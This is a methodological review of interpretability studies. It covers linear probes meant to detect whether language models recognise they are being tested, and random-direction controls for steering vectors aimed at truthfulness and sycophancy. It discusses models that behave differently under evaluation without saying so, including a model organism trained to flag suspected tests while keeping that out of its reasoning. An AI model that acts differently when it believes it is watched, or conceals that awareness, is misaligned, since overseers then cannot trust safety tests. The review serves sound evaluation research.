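Safety tests rely on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and it may not mention the test in its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, the newer version identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the older one, but it raised the subject unasked only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent. Asking the model does not solve the problem, because the question itself suggests a test. Some researchers have therefore looked for test-awareness in the model's activations.

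### The claim and its trend with size

Most of this work follows the method of Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote 203 questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. For each question, they recorded Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations at the answer letter, once with the letter for "yes" filled in and once with the letter for "no". At each layer, the difference between the mean "yes" and mean "no" activations gives a direction. A new prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens' activations onto that direction.

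Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment, meaning ordinary use. The probe's AUROC at its best layer was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random vector at the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature rather than exploiting spurious correlations. The probe also classified 81 percent of the role-play prompts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception study as tests. If it does measure awareness of being tested, such datasets may not show how models behave when they believe the situation is real.

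Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a single score, the largest distance from chance at any layer $\ell$:

$$S = \max_\ell \,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert.$$

A direction that ranks the prompts in reverse scores as high as one that ranks them correctly. The score rose with model size, and Chaudhary and colleagues described the rise as a power law that could forecast test-awareness in future models. They left out the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, and cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data.

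Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, added Qwen back to the analysis and found a different pattern. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, the best layer's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. Among three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which performed close to chance when Manek asked it directly which prompts were tests. Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones.

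### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Researchers can word the contrast between tests and ordinary use in many ways, and the recipe doesn't specify which to use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the choice matters. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as part of a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test introduction with each ordinary-use one to get 36 framings. One test introduction describes a supervised trial that an oversight team is watching live, and one ordinary-use introduction describes the model as an agent halfway through a job for a waiting user. The task text that follows is byte-identical, so only the introductions can cause differences among the 36 resulting directions.

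Noël scored every direction on the same 400 prompts as the earlier studies, using the same best-layer score $S$. The main results come from four Qwen2.5 models. Here are three framings that share the oversight introduction and differ only in the deployment introduction:

| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the middle of a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
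| Model behind a busy app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could have reported that test-awareness increases with model size, decreases with it or is unrelated to it, depending on which deployment introduction they used. Across all 36 framings, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to 0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

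With only four models, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance. Noël therefore split the scoring prompts into random halves and computed the slope of each framing's trend on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller samples, so the choice of scoring prompts explains little of the variation in slopes. But both halves use the same four models, so the check can't show whether a framing with a rising trend here would have one in other models. When Noël repeated the design on two more families, some correlations were again negative, but 67 percent were positive in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo-2. Larger models may really tend to score higher, but a single framing could easily miss or reverse that trend.

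The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same framing but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Between different framings, the similarity averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. That is still far more overlap than two random vectors would have in a space with this many dimensions, and about 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings.

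### How little of the score belongs to the model

Noël next borrowed a method from educational testing, where an exam result depends on the student but also on the examiner and the questions. The method splits the variance in the scores into parts due to the model, the framing, the scoring prompts and their combinations. The model accounted for 0.8 percent. A more useful quantity is the reliability of a ranking of models, which is 1 if a repeat with new framings and new prompts would reproduce the ranking and 0 if the repeat would be unrelated to it. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of prompts,

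$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_r^2/(kn)},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mf}^2$ measures how differently the models respond to the framings, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ does the same for the prompts, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the remainder.

With one framing and one block of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because adding prompts doesn't reduce $\sigma_{mf}^2$, which is 13.4 times as large as $\sigma_{mi}^2$. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine framings if models differ as much as the published scores imply. No number of framings would be enough if models differ only as much as Noël measured.

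These figures come from four models in one family, Qwen2.5, and Noël says their magnitudes do not carry over to other families. The model's share of the variance was 3.2 percent for Qwen3 and 13.1 percent for OLMo-2, with reliabilities of 0.067 and 0.263. The largest of the four Qwen2.5 models is about 14 times the size of the smallest, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues' models span a factor of about 260, and a wider range allows larger differences between models. Noël also concedes that the 36 framings were designed, not sampled from what researchers actually write, so a less varied set would have given framing a smaller share.

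Noël attributes the disagreement between the two earlier studies to framing, because both correlations fall within the range that the 36 framings produced. This is weak evidence, because that range, from −0.988 to 0.939, includes almost every possible correlation. Both studies appear to have used Nguyen and colleagues' contrast questions. If so, the wording of the contrast cannot explain their disagreement. They did test different models, as Noël also points out.

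Details missing from published descriptions could also have contributed. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers they included, whether they dropped blank tokens and how the file encoded line breaks. In one analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, a change in line breaks alone reversed the sign of a headline result.

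### What word counts can do

Noël also tested whether the 400 prompts could be sorted into testing and deployment without a model's activations. A bag-of-words classifier with 725 word features reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled. Words like "choices", "would" and "say" pointed to testing, and "write", "message" and "me" pointed to deployment. The vocabulary differs because the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users.

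Nguyen and colleagues' text baselines were too weak to reveal this. Length and special-character count each get an AUROC of only about 0.6 on these prompts, but that rules out only two of thousands of surface features.

The word-count classifier's 0.993 can't be compared directly with the probe's score. As Noël acknowledges, the classifier learns from the labels of the set it is scored on, whereas the probe's direction comes from other prompts and never uses those labels. A fair comparison would give both the same training data. The result does show that any direction related to format or vocabulary could separate the two groups, so a high score on them is weak evidence of test-awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) still builds a probe from these 400 prompts. It balances the order of the answer options so that the probe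 can't rely on the letter A or B, but the difference in vocabulary remains.

### A null that also picks its best layer

A score of $S = 0$ would mean that no layer separates the prompts at all, which practically never happens, even for a direction with no content. Suppose such a direction has AUROCs of 0.53, 0.44, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.61 at five layers. Their distances from 0.5 average about 0.06, but a researcher who reports the best layer reports 0.11.

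Now suppose that the real direction reaches 0.13 at its best layer. That score should be compared with 0.11, the meaningless direction's score at its own best layer, because comparing it with 0 or with the average of 0.06 would make the signal look too clear. The comparison also needs many meaningless directions. If their best-layer scores average 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the real direction is only one standard deviation above the average, and a meaningless direction would often score as high by chance. Noël's four Qwen2.5 models have between 24 and 36 layers. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 24 layers give fewer than 24 independent chances of a high score, but certainly more than one.

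Nguyen and colleagues picked the layer where their probe did best, but did not pick the best layer for the random vectors they compared it with. The probe's score of 0.816 is 0.316 from chance, further from chance than any of Manek's Qwen scores, and it may well survive a stricter comparison. Finding out would require running that comparison on the 70-billion-parameter model.

Noël's main control is a label-shuffled direction, a relative of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the published recipe, each question $i$ contributes the difference between two activations, $a_i$ for one answer and $b_i$ for the other. The control keeps everything else the same and flips the sign of each difference at random:

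$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1.$$

This removes the consistent contrast between "yes" and "no". Noël drew 200 such directions for each comparison, took the best layer for each direction, and called the average the floor.

Manek's released notebook contains two ways of formatting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both on four Qwen2.5 models. Across the eight combinations, the floor was between 70 and 116 percent of the published score. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below the floor under both formats (0.220 and 0.203). For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the floor under one format and only 0.18 above it under the other. If a score must be two standard deviations above the floor to pass, one model passed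 under the first format and two others passed under the second.

Picking the best layer only partly explains why the floors are so high. The two groups of prompts also differ in so many respects that almost any direction separates them a little. Even at a single layer, arbitrary directions had an average AUROC of about 0.6. A published score near the floor shows that these prompts are poorly suited to finding a representation of being tested, not that the model lacks one. Noël makes no claim about whether such a representation exists.

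The same problem appears with refusal. Noël built refusal directions from a widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions, which a bag-of-words classifier also separated with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone reached 0.799. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering both test-awareness and refusal, only three directions scored more than two standard deviations above their floor. However, the real refusal directions had AUROCs near 1, and since no score can lie further than 0.5 from chance, they had little room to rise above the floor. A small margin for refusal may therefore reflect this limit more than the direction itself.

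### What remains of the two trends

Picking the best layer does not explain Chaudhary and colleagues' trend, which remained after the one correction Noël could apply. This correction subtracts the gain expected by chance from picking the best of a model's layers, given how many it has. The gain was 30 percent of the typical published score, but it hardly depended on model size, so the correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

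Label-shuffled directions or other framings might still explain the result. To test these explanations, Noël would have needed the original contrast prompts and new runs of 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Two of the released data files also seem to have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others. Reading them as stored reproduces the published figure, but swapping them back does not. The sign of the trend depends on which reading is right, and this remains unresolved. Noël reported the discrepancy to the researchers and takes no position on it.

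Manek's finding about depth is weaker. AUROC is often nearly the same at many layers, so a small change in the prompts can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer typically varied across 26 percent of the network, and in one case across 83 percent. The depth may still shift with model size, but the position of a single best layer is too unstable to show it.

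The scores that led Chaudhary and colleagues to exclude Qwen have more than one possible explanation. If leaked benchmark questions had inflated the small Qwen models' scores, those models should have come out ahead under every framing, but they did so under only 18 of the 36. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it shows that the pattern can appear or disappear with a change in wording alone.

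### Format as a confound, and as a clue

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation directly. Probe studies often contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, so the prompts that are tests are also the only ones that look like a benchmark. Devbunova added ordinary requests that look like a benchmark and tests that look like conversation. A language model produced the first kind by rewriting real users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The second kind were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models follow dialogue. The benchmark questions and the original user messages had matching lengths.

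These are the percentages of prompts that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests:

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The ordinary probe's classifications depended almost entirely on format. Tone made no difference, since the probe still classified nearly all user messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in formal academic language. When the training data included all four groups, format no longer predicted the label, and the probe classified each group correctly most of the time.

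Devbunova takes the second row as evidence that a linear probe can learn the context when format no longer reveals it. But the training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead. An opening line from MuTual contains little to indicate that it is part of a test, so the 100 percent score on that group is a reason to suspect this. Devbunova calls the group a proxy and notes that the study covers only one model. Training the probe on three of the groups and testing it on a new source of conversational tests would be more informative.

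The first row has another possible reading. A user's question with four lettered options looks like an exam question, and a model could reasonably take it for one. The 94.5 percent would then correctly reflect how the model treats the prompts, even though it is wrong about where they came from. Format is a confound if the probe is supposed to detect the true context, but if the probe is supposed to detect the model's own guess, format may be the evidence for that guess. Labels that record only a prompt's source can't distinguish these two cases.

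Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied both questions in 37 open models. They first asked the models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, and performance rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. On Devbunova's four groups of prompts, the best model dropped to 0.622. Some of the better performers fell to chance, including Gemma 2 9B, which went from 0.676 to 0.508. So the models' stated judgments, like the ordinary probe, depend heavily on format.

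Nayan and colleagues rewrote the 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewrites of prompts it had not seen. The researchers conclude that the rewrites disrupt the model's answers but not its internal distinction between testing and deployment.

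This probe was trained on labels from the dataset used to score it, so Noël's word counter is a fair baseline. The word counter scores 0.993 on the original prompts, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so a comparison on the rewrites would be more informative. If a word counter trained on the originals also stayed near 0.98 on the rewrites, the probe's robustness would not be evidence of test-awareness. Nayan and colleagues also found that, across the models, the strength of the probe signal was unrelated to how well a model could identify tests when asked (a rank correlation of −0.11), which gives some reason to doubt that the probe measures test-awareness.

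Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the multiple-choice questions. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user", then tested them on real user messages and questions from the MASK honesty benchmark. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, and a control with random probes did not account for this. However, benchmark questions and user messages differ in many ways besides their purpose.

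The same study also checked whether models mention being tested more often on prompts that score as more test-like, as they should if the direction tracks awareness. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the strongest correlation for random directions, which was also taken from the best layer. The comparison with random directions is fair, but the test is weak because at least 93.9 percent of the responses showed no sign of awareness, so the probe had very little to predict.

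Donnelly and colleagues tried to obtain the missing label, which would record whether the model took a prompt for a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified it as one of these models, the model added § to 99.7 percent of its answers to MMLU exam questions and 14.8 percent of its answers to real user messages. When the system prompt also said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the model added § to fewer than 1 percent of its answers on every dataset.

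Ten probes built on the original model were then used to predict the symbol before it appeared. Each test stayed within one dataset, so recognising the dataset was no help. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. It reached 0.794 on user messages but was near chance on two of the others. The four directions built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them, built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. But every prompt in that set began with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

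The training may have changed how the model represents tests, so probes built on the original model could fail on the trained one even if they worked on the original. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because it tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test item, but not where it had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour. Only 5 percent of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, carried the symbol, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the kind of test that most concerns safety researchers.

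## Steering toward truthful answers compared with random directions

When a model usually answers wrongly, adding any vector that strongly affects it will correct some of its answers. A "truth" vector can therefore improve accuracy without representing truth, although the improvement seems to be stronger evidence than any classification score. To test for this, researchers compare their vectors with random ones. How much they learn depends on where the random vectors point and how strongly they affect the model.

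### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The attention module in each layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each produce a small vector. For every head, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy. The researchers picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $x$ of each one whenever the model generated a token:

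$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is a direction of length 1, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The study also measured how far steering moved the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. It used the KL divergence, which compares the probability $p(w)$ of each token before steering with its probability $q(w)$ afterwards:

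$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if steering does not change the next-token probabilities. If a model had two possible next tokens and steering moved their probabilities from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the divergence would be about 0.10.

| Direction | Strength α | True and informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 25.7 | 0 |
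| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 28.8 | 0.27 |

The difference in means raised the main score by 11.8 points, and the random direction raised it by 0.7. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction and found the results stable over five runs. But the last column shows that the random direction changed the model's predictions less than a tenth as much as the difference in means did, so it had less chance of improving or worsening the answers.

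Even if the vector beat random directions in a fair comparison, other explanations would remain possible. Many correct answers in TruthfulQA deny something, such as the reference answer that nothing in particular happens if you smash a mirror. A vector that made the model deny things more often would therefore raise the score without representing truth. However, steering with the same vector also raised accuracy on MMLU's exam questions from 35.7 to 40.2 percent, which a tendency to deny things would not easily explain. Accuracy also rose by 4.7 and 1.5 points on two other question-answering datasets, but the study didn't report results for random directions on any of the three.

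Prompting with examples improved answers more than steering did. When each approach could use only 5 percent of the questions, prompting scored 49.5 percent, steering scored 43.5 percent, and combining them scored 51.4 percent.

### Sycophancy vectors and a test with random noise

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues also steered against sycophancy, which can make a model give up a true answer to please the user, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They used multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic option. They appended the letter of the sycophantic answer to one copy of each question and the letter of the other answer to a second copy, then averaged the difference in activations at that letter across questions. The two copies differ only in the letter, but the resulting vector can partly encode the letters themselves.

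On Llama 2 13B Chat, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding it should have raised the probability but lowered it to 0.60. On open-ended questions, steering the 7B model had the expected effect in both directions. GPT-4's sycophancy ratings, on a ten-point scale, averaged 0.26 after subtraction, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 after addition. When a vector and its opposite both lower a score, the disturbance from steering may account for part of the change, and random vectors would help to measure how much. Panickssery and colleagues mainly compared their vectors with system prompts and finetuning, which tests how useful the vectors are but not what they represent.

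In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested random vectors, though not for truthfulness. They made an anger vector by subtracting GPT-2-XL's activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger", then compared it with random noise of the same norm at each token position. The noise had little visible effect on the text. They then scaled the noise up tenfold, to the strength at which the anger vector worked well. This noticeably shifted the output, but the text remained about as coherent.

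Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed next-token probabilities less than noise of equal length did. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector's effects were more targeted. They also built a vector from typed gibberish, and it disrupted the model's writing even though noise of similar length had not. A vector built from real activations can evidently be more disruptive than noise, even when the text behind it is meaningless.

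### Where random directions point

A random vector in a space with many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any particular vector. To see why, take a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, and no component is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine between the random vector and a fixed direction is simply its component along that direction. It therefore averages zero and has a standard deviation of

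$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Activations in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and the steering vector has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Nearly all random directions are therefore within two degrees of a right angle to the steering vector. A direction with a cosine of 0.3, which is still about 73 degrees away, would be more than 20 standard deviations from the average, so a researcher drawing random vectors would almost certainly never test one.

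A random-direction control compares the steering vector only with directions nearly orthogonal to it. Outperforming them shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that it works better than directions that partly overlap with it. Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction, which had more than half the effect of their truth direction, was a tougher comparison.

### Why equal length is not equal strength

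Later layers respond strongly to some directions and largely ignore others, so two vectors of the same length can change the output by very different amounts. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, the change in the output and the change in a behaviour score $s$ are roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx c\; v \cdot \nabla s.$$

The matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction, and $\nabla s$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Vectors of the same length can have different values of $v^\top F v$, so a random vector could have no effect on truthfulness just because it has little effect on the model's predictions.

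Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) fix this in *SteerCheck* by matching the KL divergence. They run the model on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour and adjust each direction's strength until the average KL divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the behaviour scores. Every direction then disturbs ordinary text by about the same amount, so any remaining difference in the behaviour score comes from what the disturbance does rather than its size, at least for prompts like the neutral ones.

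The same formulas allow a rough correction of the TruthfulQA comparison. KL divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so raising the random direction's KL divergence from 0.02 to 0.27 would take steering about 3.7 times as strong. If the score grew in proportion to strength, the random direction's gain would rise from 0.7 to about 2.6 points, still far below 11.8. But these approximations hold only for weak steering, and Luo and colleagues found in their own data that the effect was not proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The correction suggests that unequal strength doesn't explain most of the 11.8-point gain, but only an experiment could confirm this.

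### Three kinds of control direction

*SteerCheck* tests a vector built by contrastive activation addition to make Qwen3-14B prefer truthful answers to sycophantic ones. On 128 test items, the vector raised the gap between the model's scores for the two answers by an average of 4.23. The study compared this with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

- random directions in the whole activation space;
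- random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most;
- label-shuffled directions, which use the same pairs of examples as the real vector but randomly swap which answer counts as truthful.

| Control directions | Standard deviation of cosine with real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above 4.23 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
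| Whole space | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Main subspace | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

If the real vector lies entirely in the eight-dimensional subspace, its cosines with random directions from that subspace should have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35. The measured value in the second row is only slightly lower, so almost all of the real vector must lie in the subspace. Random directions restricted to this subspace are a much harder control to beat than unrestricted ones.

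Each p-value starts from the share of draws that did at least as well as the real vector, counting the real vector itself. If no other draw did as well, the share is 1/321, and correcting for three comparisons gives 0.009. For the shuffled directions it is 5/321, or 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues set in advance. The vector would have passed if two shuffled directions had beaten it instead of four, and it would also have passed at the more common threshold of 0.05.

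The study also set a second condition, meant to catch vectors that help on average but harm some items. The vector did badly on it, moving at least seven of the 128 items by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. Nearly all the random directions from the whole space did at least as well on this measure, as did over two fifths of those from the main subspace and about a quarter of the shuffled ones. Luo and colleagues didn't establish how often a good vector would fail this condition, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity rather than evidence against it.

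### How much a random push can do

Random directions in *SteerCheck* moved the score toward the truthful answer by 1.12 on average, 26.5 percent of the real vector's effect. If reversing a direction simply reversed its effect, this average would be zero, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The positive average means that disturbing the model in itself favoured the truthful answers on these items. But disturbance can't explain the whole effect, because reversing the real vector moved the score 3.90 away from the truthful answer.

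After the main analysis, the researchers grouped all 960 control directions by their cosine with the real vector:

| Average cosine with real vector | Average effect | Share of real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.4 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.7 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.1 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 3.8 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 4.1 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 4.2 | 100% |

Directions 73 degrees away from the vector, at a cosine similarity of about 0.30, had nearly three quarters of its effect. Similarity may not explain all of the rise in effect between zero and 0.30, because most directions near zero come from the whole space while those at 0.30 come from the other two groups. Still, the effect rises so little between 0.69 and 1.00 that the experiment can't show that the real vector is the one right direction.

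Luo and colleagues also constructed directions with a chosen cosine to $\nabla s$. One with a cosine of only 0.07 had an effect of 2.92, while the largest effect among the 320 random directions from the whole space was 2.78. A vector can therefore have a larger effect than random directions even when it is nearly orthogonal to the direction that matters for the behaviour.

Random directions do much less in some other studies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered sycophancy with differences in means and tested three random directions on 20 open-ended prompts. In three comparisons, the average change in the sycophancy score was +4.0, −3.6 and +1.0, with uncertainties of 2.6, 2.2 and 2.1, so none is clearly different from zero. The random vectors in *From Geometry to Behavior* left the score for explaining by analogy almost unchanged.

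The type of measurement may explain much of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues measured the gap between two answer scores, which can change even when the answer doesn't, whereas a small shift may not affect a rating of the finished text. The steering strengths may also differ, since vectors of the same length don't necessarily produce the same KL divergence. Whatever the reason, a researcher can't assume from another study that random directions have no effect.

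Three random directions are also too few for a strict test. Even if the real vector beats all of them, the p-value can't be lower than 1/4. Luo and colleagues had the same problem in their first attempt. With 100 draws of each kind, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 0.030.

### Why shuffled directions resemble the real one

A direction built from shuffled labels can still be similar to the original. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it.

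Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of examples, and the difference in activations within each pair has 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units in directions unrelated to the other pairs. Averaging the 100 differences keeps the 3 shared units but reduces the unrelated part to about 0.4, because the average of independent contributions shrinks with the square root of their number. The resulting vector points nearly along the shared direction.

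If the researcher flips the sign of each difference at random, the shared part mostly cancels too. But the two signs rarely come up equally often, so a remainder of around 0.3 is left, with either sign. The unrelated part is still about 0.4. The shuffled vector therefore has a length of about 0.5, roughly a sixth of the real one's, but its cosine with the shared direction is typically 0.3/0.5, or 0.6 in size. Scaling the vector up to match the KL divergence turns this small remainder into a large push along or against the shared direction. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower the cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate.

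In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

$$A = \frac{\text{typical size of a pair's difference along the real vector}}{\text{typical total length of a pair's difference}},$$

where "typical" means the root mean square. For the Qwen3-14B vector, $A$ is 0.61 and the measured value is 0.58. Luo and colleagues simulated shuffled directions for 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset from two related Qwen series, and the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

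The p-value of 0.016 is still valid if the two answers in each pair are interchangeable when there is no real effect. In that case, the real vector would be just another shuffled draw and would seldom rank this high. But some of the shuffled vectors were near copies of the real one and had almost the same effect, so missing the threshold doesn't show that a meaningless direction would have worked as well.

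This may also be relevant to the high scores that Noël found for label-shuffled directions in test-awareness. Noël's score ignores whether a ranking is reversed, so even shuffled directions that pointed the opposite way from the real one could have scored well. Measuring the cosines between the shuffled directions and the real one would show whether such alignment raised the scores.

Shuffled labels remain useful for exposing directions that come from overfitting. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. With 52 examples from 13 questions, a difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out results were 0.582 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and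 0.548 for Llama-3.2-1B. The thresholds from shuffled labels were 0.574 and 0.581, so Qwen barely passed and Llama failed. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided beforehand to try an intervention only if the AUROC reached 0.70, so they ran none, and their results don't show whether steering along these directions would have worked.

### Whether any vector can pass

A failed test is hard to interpret if no vector could have passed it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the test on a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and on another that makes its language less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 control directions of each kind. The French vector passed every condition on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while the toxicity vector passed only on DeepSeek. None of these three results holds when the check allows the two orientations of a pair to be slightly unequal in probability.

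These positive controls also used a different kind of shuffling, which swapped exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. In the example with 100 pairs, swapping exactly half would cancel the shared 3 units and leave only the unrelated part. Balanced shuffling may therefore produce fewer near copies of the real vector and make the test easier to pass. The French result shows that a strong vector can meet the second condition, but not how one would do against the original shuffled directions.

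### Truthfulness or opposition to the user

A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy could make a model more truthful, or it could just make the model contradict the user. These effects look the same when the user is wrong. Comparing the vector with random directions can't distinguish them, because either kind of vector would outperform a random one.

Luo and colleagues built new vectors from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and tested them on separate FEVER claims. On Qwen3-14B, the vector widened the gap in favour of the correct answer but did not reliably improve accuracy. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the vector did not pass on either measure, and on Gemma-3-27B, it shifted the gap slightly toward the incorrect answer.

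They then applied the Qwen and DeepSeek vectors to 64 science facts, each in one version where the user has the fact wrong and one where the user has it right. They ran two tests on each model, one scoring a choice between complete answers and the other scoring the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations. In all four tests, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, so a study that used only those prompts would have reported success. But in three of the four, steering lowered the correct answer's score when the user was right, by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the 0.10 the researchers had decided to tolerate. One would expect this pattern from a vector that opposes the user. The data used to build the vectors may have encouraged this opposition, because the preferred answers began with "No" and the others with "Yes".

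The exception was when Qwen chose between complete answers. The correct answer's score then rose for both kinds of user, but accuracy with mistaken users still fell from 79.7 to 78.1 percent.

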